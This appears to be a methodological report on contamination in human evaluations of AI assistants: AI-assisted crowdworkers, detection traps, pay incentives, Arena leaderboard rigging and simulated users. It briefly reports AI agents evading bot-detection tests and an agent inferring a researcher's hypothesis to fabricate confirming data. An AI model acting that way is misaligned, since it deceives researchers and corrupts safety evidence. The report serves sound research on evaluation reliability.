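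Automated respondents seem to have been rare on Prolific in 2026, but not everywhere. How long they stay rare there depends partly on what it costs to run an agent. One agent whose designer knew the tests in advance evaded all four it tried to beat, but each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this because AI agents keep getting cheaper. Interactive evaluations also pay more than short surveys. A 20-minute study at Prolific's recommended $12 an hour pays $4, so agents would not have to get much cheaper to make a profit.

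### What contamination does to a result

The simplest model treats AI-assisted responses as empty. Suppose two groups of participants use different assistants, the true difference in their average ratings is $\delta$, and a share $c$ of the data shows no difference at all because a chatbot gave the same ratings in both groups. The observed difference is

$$\delta_{\text{obs}} = (1 - c)\,\delta$$

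The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the researcher needs $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many participants.

| Share of empty data | Effect that remains | Participants needed, if 1,000 would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1,020 |
| 9% | 91% | 1,208 |
| 30% | 70% | 2,041 |

If 1% of workers answer with an AI model, a study needs almost no extra people to make up for it, and at 9% most developers could afford the extra people. At 84%, the share that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, the study would need almost 38 times as many people.

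Asher and colleagues simulated the problem and found a larger increase in the required sample, of up to 30% more participants. One likely reason is that AI-assisted responses add variance as well as carrying no information. The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If 9% of a sample scores one standard deviation higher, the variance rises by about 8%, and the sample-size multiplier rises from 1.21 to 1.31.

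The same model applies to reports of harm. If 2% of real participants would report harm and 9% of the sample is AI that never does, the observed rate is 1.8%. For the advice assistant, zero reports from 1,000 workers would become zero reports from about 910 people, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Real contamination can also push a result in one direction. If people give an average answer of $m_h$ and AI-assisted responses average $m_a$, the error in the overall average is

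$$c\,(m_a - m_h)$$

and collecting more data does not shrink it. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. As a result, the Mechanical Turk sample appeared far more tolerant of AI use than the people tested in person (2.33 against 0.86). After the researchers removed the flagged responses, its average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant.

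Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which a 4.4% rate of AI assistance inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. By the formula above, the assisted answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points. A difference that large can happen on some questions but is unlikely on most.

Estimates of rare outcomes are more easily distorted. Suppose 0.2% of real participants would report harm, and 1% of the responses come from AI models, half of which report harm because they infer that the researcher is looking for it. The observed rate is then about 0.7%, more than three times the true one. Westwood found that his agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it, so this kind of inference is realistic. In a comparison of two assistants, such responses could create a difference in reported harm that no human participant experienced.

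### Detection and where it fails

Keystroke records are the best single signal of AI use so far. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, typing patterns flagged every commercial agent that worked on its own and none of the people tested in person. They were less reliable when a person helped the agent, and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, then passed the typing test in more than a third of runs. Keystroke records also miss a worker who reads a suggestion on a phone and retypes it. They reveal little about ratings, because a click looks the same whether the worker or a model chose the number.

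Hidden instructions can reveal AI use because software reads text that people can't see. A researcher adds a transparent line to the page telling any AI model to give an unlikely answer, then looks for that answer. Two of Zhang's final five tests work this way. Rilla and colleagues warn that more advanced agents may recognise the trap and ignore it, and a worker who types the question into a separate chatbot doesn't pass on the hidden line.

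Ordinary attention checks are nearly useless for detecting AI agents, since language models follow simple instructions well. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that four such checks caught only 32% of agent runs in Prolific's internal testing, while 14% of the human participants failed them. Questions that a model can answer and most people can't performed barely better than chance in Gordon's test, but a version with several parts was one of Zhang's most effective tests. Some of the tests that Zhang's team discarded had flagged more than 16% of in-person participants, so a researcher who used them without trying them on people first would have mistaken many human workers for agents.

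In practice, many researchers rely on their own impressions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 58 had used it to evaluate model outputs and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion. Neither clue is dependable. When Xu and Malkin rated answers by eye, they missed 11 participants flagged by their pasting and self-report criteria, and suspected six whom those criteria had not flagged. The flagged participants also took longer than the rest (a median of ten minutes against six), although the difference was not statistically significant.

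A peer-prediction score measures how much information an answer carries about other participants' answers to the same item. It doesn't require behavioural traces, and random clicking scores close to zero. However, AI-assisted responses tend to resemble one another. On one measure of similarity, the AI-written summaries in the study by Veselovsky and colleagues scored 46% and the human ones 27%. Unless the score corrects for what a chatbot would have said, a group of workers who all use ChatGPT will look like excellent raters. The method also needs several people to judge the same item, whereas in an interactive evaluation each participant usually rates a different conversation.

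Prolific offers two checks for surveys built in the software Qualtrics. The first, released in May 2025, looks for AI-written text by tracking more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of participants in the company's tests. It covers only open questions, so it would miss help with choices and ratings, which made up half of the assisted submissions in the donated histories. The second, released in February 2026, looks for automated respondents on every type of question. It caught all 125 agent runs in internal testing, and Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, promises researchers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. A developer who runs an evaluation in its own chat window can't assume that either check covers it.

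Stricter identity checks would make it more likely that respondents are human, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that such checks drive away people with reason to avoid a registry, such as undocumented workers and political minorities. That would make the sample less representative.

### Deterrence

Asking workers not to use AI is easy and helps somewhat. Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summarising task. Directly asking workers not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy the text, cut estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. Asking them to summarise "in your own words" had no clear effect. One drawback was that workers who were asked not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

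On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the participants they asked to promise not to use AI and four of those they didn't ask, a difference that could be due to chance. They also tried three browser agents in February 2026, and the request stopped some of them. When the survey asked for authentic human answers, Claude's agent refused all 30 times. Perplexity's completed the survey seven times out of 30, each time selecting the option that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Gemini's never completed any version of the survey.

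Blocking copy and paste is riskier. On Mechanical Turk, it reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave junk answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes the best evidence of who used AI. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

### AI use inside live conversations

None of these prevalence studies gives a separate figure for live conversations with an assistant. Sehgal's records combine many kinds of study, and the others examined surveys or summaries. The closest figure comes from HUMAINE, where fewer than 1.6% of participants had to leave after three warnings. But the warnings were for one-word messages as well as pasted ones, so the figure doesn't isolate AI use. It also excludes participants who pasted only two messages or who retyped AI text instead of pasting it.

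Workers could use AI more often when conversing with an assistant than when answering surveys, because conversations consist of open text, which is where workers have used AI most. But they could also use it less, because a short, careless message can still get a full reply, so they have little to gain by having a chatbot write it. Workers are probably most tempted to use AI when the instructions demand long messages, many turns or an invented personal problem, and when they write feedback at the end.

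Detection also needs adapting, because people who use assistants in earnest often paste in things such as emails, test results or a letter from a landlord. A rule that excludes sessions with pasted text would discard some of the most realistic ones, and a block on pasting would prevent them. The developer of the advice assistant would have to record the pasted text itself and judge whether it is, for example, a blood test or a message that ChatGPT wrote. Because the assistant discusses health and money, this would mean storing sensitive material, and participants need to know that before they agree to take part.

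## Attention, pay and gaming

A worker who writes every message without a chatbot's help can still put no effort into the study. They might type "ok" or "tell me more" until they reach the required number of turns, replying before anyone could have read the assistant's last answer. The assistant's side of the transcript would still look normal. They might then give every quality the same score, which survey researchers call straight-lining.

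Timing is the simplest check of attention. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 300-word reply takes more than a minute, and a participant who responds after eight seconds can at most have skimmed it. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had visitors to a website and a conference compare answers from pairs of anonymous models, and counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers. It also included attention checks in which one of the two answers was off-topic. Visitors passed 100 of 102 checks, but only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes passed the reading-time rule and other filters. People can spot an off-topic answer without reading closely enough to judge between two sensible ones, so passing the attention checks doesn't show that a visitor read carefully.

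Live monitoring gives participants a chance to improve before the session is wasted. HUMAINE used it to warn them about one-word and pasted messages. But real users also send one-word messages, such as "why?", so discouraging them may make the study's conversations wordier than real ones.

### Pew's test of three screening methods

The most detailed recent measurements of careless answering come from surveys. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center study that surveyed 11,114 American adults from a commercial survey marketplace in November 2024. Mercer defines bogus respondents as people who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish and collect the reward.

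The study compared three ways of removing them. The first was to include trap questions about things that almost certainly never happened to the respondent. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. The second was a commercial prescreening system that tests people with a few questions before the survey and inspects their device and connection. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and kept only those it could find in a national file of registered voters.

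| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. Matching to the voter file made the data worse because it mostly removed people who had declined to give their details, who were the better respondents. Only 3% of them said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. The developer of the advice assistant might lose good respondents in the same way by demanding proof of identity in a study about health and money.

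Mercer points out that nobody can directly observe how many bogus respondents each method caught or how many honest ones it excluded. The more familiar checks, which look for people who answer very fast or give the same answer to question after question, miss most bogus respondents.

Bogus answers also followed patterns. Respondents who said "yes" to ten or more questions favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points, even though the survey randomised the order of the two names. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden by at least 34 points, so Mercer suspects that many of them name whoever won. They also disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because studies often look for such people. A developer who wants to know how an assistant affects young adults may therefore get less reliable data about them than about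 older adults.

### Differences between platforms

Some platforms vet their workers and get much better data. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agreed with one should have disagreed with the other, and on Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect platform they mostly did. On Mechanical Turk, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Careless workers produce this pattern by choosing similar answers all the way down the page, which is worse than adding noise because it reverses the direction of the result.

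Common remedies did not eliminate the contradictions. Kay removed people who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. He also recruited a second sample of 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* suggests why such checks fail. Participants from Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics passed similar numbers of three attention checks, averaging 2.28 and 2.36. But on the infrequency scale, a less familiar measure that counts improbable answers from 0 to 44, the Mechanical Turk group scored 20.8 and the Qualtrics group 4.2. Prolific's participants did best on both measures. Experienced workers have probably learned to recognize the usual checks.

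*Data quality in online human-subjects research*, an older comparison by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, also found better data from Prolific and CloudResearch than from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics and undergraduates. All of these results concern surveys. They justify choosing a vetted pool for an interactive evaluation, but a worker who reads short statements carefully may still skim the sixth long reply from a chatbot.

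### Why carelessness matters most for rare harms

Suppose an assistant harms 1% of attentive participants, all of whom report it, while 5% of the sample answers at random and says "yes" half the time. The reported rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 3.45\%$$

This is more than three times the true rate, and random clicks account for 72% of the reports. The same 5% would hardly affect a common outcome. If 40% of attentive participants found the assistant helpful, the measured rate would be 40.5%.

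Even if trap questions removed four fifths of the random clickers and nobody else, the reported rate would still be about 1.5%. But in a sample of 1,000, the 3.45% reported without screening is only about 35 people, so the developer can read all their transcripts to check what the assistant said. That won't settle every case, but it should expose a participant who reported harm after typing only "ok" and "next".

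In the first section's example, nobody reported harm by mistake, so a comparison of two assistants still gave the right ratio. Random clicks distort the ratio as well as the rates. If a second assistant harms 2% of attentive participants, twice as many as the first, the study will report 4.4%, and the second assistant will look only 28% more harmful than the first.

Inattention can also hide harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells people they can stop taking a prescribed drug without asking a doctor. A participant who never reads that reply will neither follow the advice nor report it. If 30% of the participants who would have been harmed by bad advice skim past it, the study will measure a harm rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 1%.

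None of the developer's 1,000 workers reported harm, so very few can have been clicking at random. If 5% had been, about 25 of them would have reported harm, and even ten random clickers would all have answered "no" only about once in a thousand studies. But workers who chose "no" every time would give the same answer as those who read everything and came to no harm. To tell them apart, the developer could ask what the assistant had recommended and include some questions that an attentive participant would have to answer with "yes".

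Real users skim too, so removing every participant who skims would leave only unusually careful readers. Bad advice might harm these readers more because they take it in, or less because they notice that it is wrong.

### Excluding people after they have met the assistant

An assistant can score too well if the participants who dislike it most quit before rating it, as discussed in the first section. Removing participants who fail a check can cause the same bias if the assistant influenced who failed.

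For example, suppose two assistants are each tested on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are anxious about their health. Each assistant harms 10% of the anxious participants and 1% of the others, so the true rate of harm is 1.9% for both. Assistant A writes long, alarming replies that leave half of its anxious participants too tired or upset to pass an attention check at the end. Assistant B's anxious participants all pass. After the exclusions, A's measured rate is 14 out of 950, or about 1.5%, while B's is still 1.9%. A now looks safer because its replies led to the exclusion of half the people it was most likely to harm.

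Reading-time rules can have a similar effect. A long answer takes longer to read, so a rule like the one in *RSI Arena* probably discards more votes from comparisons that involve verbose models.

It is safest to screen people before they use the assistant, since those exclusions can't depend on what it does. Researchers can then analyse everyone who started a conversation, report any analysis with later exclusions as a secondary result, and publish the number of exclusions for each assistant. This doesn't recover the answers of people who quit, but if 12% of assistant A's participants left or failed a check and only 3% of assistant B's did, readers will know that the comparison is unreliable.

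### What different kinds of pay reward

A flat fee rewards speed. A 20-minute study that pays $4 works out to $12 an hour for a worker who takes the full time and $30 an hour for one who finishes in eight minutes. If the developer sets a minimum, the worker can meet a 20-minute one by leaving the chat open while doing something else, and a ten-turn one most easily by sending ten short messages.

The threat of rejection, meaning refusal to pay for poor work, gives workers a reason to look diligent, but only if researchers carry it out. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* notes that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who completes a study, so careless workers on Mechanical Turk could keep a good record. This fits Kay's finding that a high approval rate did not identify good workers. In a safety study, the threat of rejection may also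 make workers hesitate to say that the developer's product did harm, because they depend on the developer's approval to be paid.

Better pay probably helps somewhat. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* cites earlier research in which fair pay reduced dropout and improved engagement, and *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that attentiveness varied with people's incentive for completing the survey. Neither result comes from conversations with an assistant. The amount of pay also isn't the only factor, since Kay offered $1.15 on every platform and got very different data.

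The closest evidence on live conversations comes from an IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). It followed two groups of annotators who talked to an assistant that answers from a collection of documents. They asked it difficult questions, checked the passages it had found and corrected its replies, to produce conversations for testing other models. Seven IBM annotators earned an hourly wage. Forty annotators at an outside firm earned a fee for each conversation the firm accepted, and might have to redo a rejected one for no extra pay.

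The hourly group's conversations averaged 7.6 turns and 7 corrected replies, compared with 4.2 turns and 3 corrected replies for the piece-rate group. The piece-rate figures cover only the conversations that passed the firm's own review, which rejected 309 of 800. The hourly group also reported spending about twice as long on each conversation. In a later review, 87% of the hourly group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the piece-rate group's, but the hourly group did the reviewing.

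Pay may not be the main cause, since this was not an experiment on pay and the groups differed in other ways. The hourly annotators could message the researchers directly and got personal feedback, while the outside group heard from them only through an intermediary. Most of the hourly annotators also had more experience. In a pilot, the two groups' conversations were about equally long (3.7 turns for the hourly group and 4.0 for the outside group). If the pay terms were the same in the pilot, they can't explain the later gap by themselves.

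The IBM task also shows the problem with rewarding workers for meeting a measurable target, whether with a bonus or by accepting their work. Reviewers wanted conversations in which the assistant struggled, and annotators could undo a question that it had answered correctly straight away. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the share of wrong answers in these conversations can't be used to estimate how often the assistant errs in ordinary use. Similarly, if the developer of the advice assistant paid a bonus for each harm reported, workers would report more harms, some of them imaginary. If it paid a bonus for long conversations, workers would pad them. Bonuses are less of a problem when they depend on the participant's own choice and the researcher wants to measure that choice, as in the Google DeepMind studies discussed later.

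Workers given the same assignment put in different amounts of effort. In a large 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, crowdworkers tried to provoke language models into harmful replies. A small share of the workers produced much of the data, and people who later judged the transcripts often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. The number of successful attacks in such a study therefore depends on a few persistent workers and on who judges the transcripts. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the worker gave up early.

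### Public leaderboards, where nobody is paid

Arena, the comparison site described in the first section, doesn't pay its voters, so nobody earns more by voting faster. But visitors come to use the models for free and have little reason to take care over a vote. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 past votes from the site, then called Chatbot Arena, and replaced some with random ones. When they replaced 10%, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down.

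Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, partly because careless votes resemble honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, but agreement among the students was very low.

Voters also favour answers that look thorough. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style by adding terms to the rating formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. Before Huang and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment, a model trained by the chipmaker NVIDIA led the best of the ten competitors by 1,182 points to 1,161. Afterwards, the two were level. A longer answer sometimes wins because it is more useful, and the formula can't fully separate that from a preference for length.

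High ratings also can't replace a safety test. The AI agents that developed the ten models received visitors' votes for use in another round of training. After that round, one model's score for harmful help on a test of dangerous requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

#### How few votes can change the leader

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three of these, or deleting five, put a different model at the top. Even 30 random changes barely affected the overall order. This is compatible with Zhao's result, since 10% of Zhao's dataset was about 5,500 votes.

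*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that removing 0.003% of votes could change which model ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were less sensitive to such removals. Both studies mainly show that the top two models were nearly tied, so a developer should not make much of being first. Neither shows that a few votes could make a poor model look excellent.

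Deliberate rigging takes more votes but is feasible. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose researchers worked with Arena on defences, recommends verifying voters' identities, limiting how often they can vote and improving detection of malicious activity.

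#### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Developers can also gain an advantage without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

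Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose $N$ identical versions have a true rating $\beta$, and each measured rating $\hat\beta_k$ contains some random error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \beta$$

If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

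Arena replied, correctly, that these two scores lay within each other's margins of error. But a company that picks its best score is exploiting random error. Arena had a stronger answer to the claim that private testing could add about 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

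Unlike an advantage due to luck, an advantage gained by tailoring a model to the voters remains when new votes are collected. Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had in effect been retired, though the official list named only 47. In their experiment, training a model partly on Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a model judge, and that private testing was open to every developer under a policy that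 had been public since March 2024.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The site also publishes a list of retired models, and a developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena has not adopted the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every private score. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like.

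The same selection can happen inside a company, where no outsider would see it. Suppose the developer of the advice assistant tested ten versions, each on 1,000 workers, and each version was harmful enough to produce two reports per study on average. Each study would have about a 14% chance of producing no reports, but the chance that at least one of the ten would produce none is about 77%. A reader who sees only "1,000 conversations and no reported harm" needs to know how many other studies the developer ran.

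## Assigned tasks, people's own needs and simulated users

Even if the developer's 1,000 workers all wrote their own messages and read every reply, they still needed something to ask about. If the developer gave each of them a problem, such as "you have had a headache for three days", the transcripts show how the assistant responds to people pretending to have that problem.

### Pretending to have a problem

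An actor knows only what is in the script. If the assistant asks whether the headache gets worse when lying down, a person with a real headache can answer, while an actor has to make something up. The script's writer also knew the diagnosis and included the symptoms that matter. A real user has to choose what to mention, and might leave out a stiff neck because it seems unrelated and talk about a stressful week instead.

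An actor also has nothing at stake. An actor won't stop taking a real drug because of advice about an imaginary illness, so researchers can't observe the harm from following such advice. A frightened person may keep pressing for reassurance until the assistant gives in, but an actor has little reason to. Role-play can also make an assistant look more dangerous than it is, because an actor may accept advice that they would check with a doctor if their own health depended on it.

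Participants also guess what a study is for and adjust their behaviour, which psychologists call a demand effect. A worker asked "Did this conversation harm you?" may say no to please the developer, or may look for faults because finding them seems to be the job. Role-play probably makes this worse, because people without a need of their own have to work out from the instructions how to behave. If the script describes an anxious patient, they will write what they think an anxious patient would write.

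Demand effects mostly cancel out in a comparison if participants can't tell which assistant they are using, but the developer of the advice assistant tested only one.

### Three ways to choose the subject

Researchers can assign a scenario, let participants talk about anything, or recruit people who have a relevant problem at the moment.

| Design | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
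| Fixed scenario | Everyone starts with the same facts, and the researcher knows the right answer | Real knowledge, real stakes and the user's own choice of what to mention |
| Free choice of topic | The assistant, the length and the pay, but not the subject | Comparable conversations, and most rare or private subjects |
| Participant's own current problem | Who qualifies for the study | A known right answer, comparable conversations and easy recruitment |

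Fixed scenarios can reveal failures that tests of the model alone miss. In a study at Oxford by Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 people used chatbots on medical scenarios. The models alone did far better than the people using them, and neither benchmarks nor simulated users predicted the failures. Since the participants were acting, the study doesn't show how often sick people would go wrong. Real patients would know their symptoms better than any script could convey, but pain or fear might make them worse at describing those symptoms.

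People who choose their own topic can pick something they are willing to talk about, but few will bring up debt or suicidal thoughts in a paid chat. This may help explain why HUMAINE's participants declared so many ties on safety.

Some studies assign tasks but give workers some choice. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, report that giving people random problems or topics leads to shallow, generic conversations. They therefore let workers pick a mathematics problem or a document to write from a list, or propose a document of their own. Workers who were writing a document first had to answer at least six questions about its content, so that they had something of their own to tell the assistant.

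In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 participants hold 2,124 conversations about planning a trip, planning a meal, choosing a gift or learning a skill. Each participant first described their real habits and preferences. Tasks were assigned at random, but participants could ask for another if the first was unrealistic or didn't fit their experience. This should remove the least convincing performances, such as a person who never travels planning a month abroad. But even participants who got a plausible travel task had no actual trip to plan. Participants also averaged 14.5 conversations over two to three hours, so many may have settled into a routine.

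Only a study of people's own problems can show whether they act on the advice and what happens to them. Recruitment is the main practical obstacle. If 2% of workers are thinking of stopping a prescribed drug, the developer has to screen 50,000 to find 1,000 of them. Workers who learn what the study is looking for can falsely claim to have the problem so they get paid, so it is better to ask about it earlier, in a general survey. Participants could also be hurt. An ethical study would probably need a clinician who can step in, which would make participants safer than ordinary users of the same assistant.

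### Topics in a study and topics in real use

A study can have realistic conversations about each subject and still have the wrong mixture of subjects. If $p_k$ is the share of real conversations about subject $k$, and $h_k$ is the rate of harm in those conversations, the overall rate is

$$H = \sum_k p_k\, h_k$$

Suppose that the advice assistant does harm in 10% of conversations about medication and 0.1% of all others, and that 2% of real conversations are about medication. The true rate of harm is then 0.30%. If participants choose their own topics and only 0.2% of them bring up medication, the study will find a rate of about 0.12%. If the developer assigns medication to half the participants, the study will find a rate of 5.05%.

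The developer can correct the mixture by taking $p_k$ from its usage logs, just as weighting corrects the mixture of people. This works only if $h_k$ is the same for paid participants as for real users of that kind, and role-play is a reason to doubt that it is. The mixture also affects comparisons between models, since a model's rank can depend on the subject, as it did in PRISM.

Paid conversations can be much narrower than real use. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used examples of how people write to assistants to make simulated users more realistic. Its 495 customer service conversations came from paid role-players, who all had a booking or an order to deal with. Its 600 general-use conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI models, and covered 72 subject areas.

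Style is harder to compare, because a fair test needs paid participants and real users with the same kind of request. Neither the planning study nor the customer-service study made that comparison. A developer with its own logs could check whether paid participants write messages of similar length to those of real users, paste in as many documents and give up as often. However, logs rarely show what people did after asking.

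### How researchers build a simulated user

With simulated users, researchers don't need to recruit people. In the simplest version, a researcher gives an AI model a goal, some private facts and the conversation so far, and asks it to write the user's next message. The assistant under test replies, and the two models continue until the simulated user stops or reaches a limit. A model judge usually then scores the conversation.

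Without the private facts, the assistant could finish the task at once, and there would be no reason to talk. People also reveal such facts gradually, so a simulator that states them all in its first message makes the assistant's job easier than it would be with real people.

*SimulatorArena* is the most favourable test of this method. Dou and colleagues paid 107 Mechanical Turk workers $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations with nine models, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about documents. They then had GPT-4o play the user on the same tasks. When the prompt contained only the task and some background, GPT-4o's messages were polite and wordy, averaging about 88 words in tutoring, compared with 16 for the workers.

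The researchers improved the simulator by giving it a profile of each worker. They used a separate prompt to extract the profile from the worker's real conversation. The profile could include what the person understood, what they wanted in the document, how carefully they wrote and how they gave feedback. A profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents.

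To check the simulators, the researchers divided each task's conversations into 27 groups, one for each model at each difficulty level or with each type of document. They ranked the groups by the workers' ratings and again by the ratings from simulated conversations. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups and $d_i$ is the difference between group $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

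The document result is less impressive than it looks because workers gave seven of the nine models similar ratings and disliked the other two, both from Microsoft's small Phi-3 family. If the six Phi-3 groups came last in both rankings and the other 21 were ordered at random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.52. A simulator can therefore achieve much of the 0.70 correlation by ranking two weak models last, which is useful but doesn't help a developer choose between two good ones.

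The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. A developer with a new group of users has no such conversations yet, and profiles from other people may not work as well. *MirrorBench* (2026), a later test of how humanlike simulated users seem, calls the two tasks narrow. Neither involves advice that could hurt anyone.

### Simulated customers and paid ones

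Customer service tasks allow a stricter test, because a database records whether the assistant did what the customer asked. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 Prolific workers play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

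The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones, probably partly because simulated customers volunteer information and rarely complain. Of the workers' messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also rated the experience more generously than people did.

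These workers were also playing a role, since they had no real flight to lose. A stranded passenger might be angrier and less clear than they were, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than the one Zhou and colleagues measured.

Stronger models won't necessarily close this gap. Among the simulators in this study, more capable models behaved more realistically only within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate users did no better overall. The agent completed fewer tasks with these models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models not following their instructions.

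A simulator can also give a nearly accurate average success rate but a misleading picture of which tasks are difficult. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of these participants on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

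Some of the first difference is expected, because each task had only five simulated runs and an agent can fail all five by bad luck. Chance explains the second difference less well, but there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

The same study found a difference between groups of users that a single simulated customer would not have shown. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

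In the planning study, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people worked step by step. The two groups also differed in engagement, feedback and awareness of the assistant's false statements. Some of these differences may not be due to the users, because the two groups had different assistants and tasks. The simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22 different tasks, while the people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and had 79.

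### Less cooperative simulators

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator more realistic by telling it to be difficult, using a prompt based on their own findings. Across 50 tasks, some behaviours became more human, but overall realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, on which people score 92.7.
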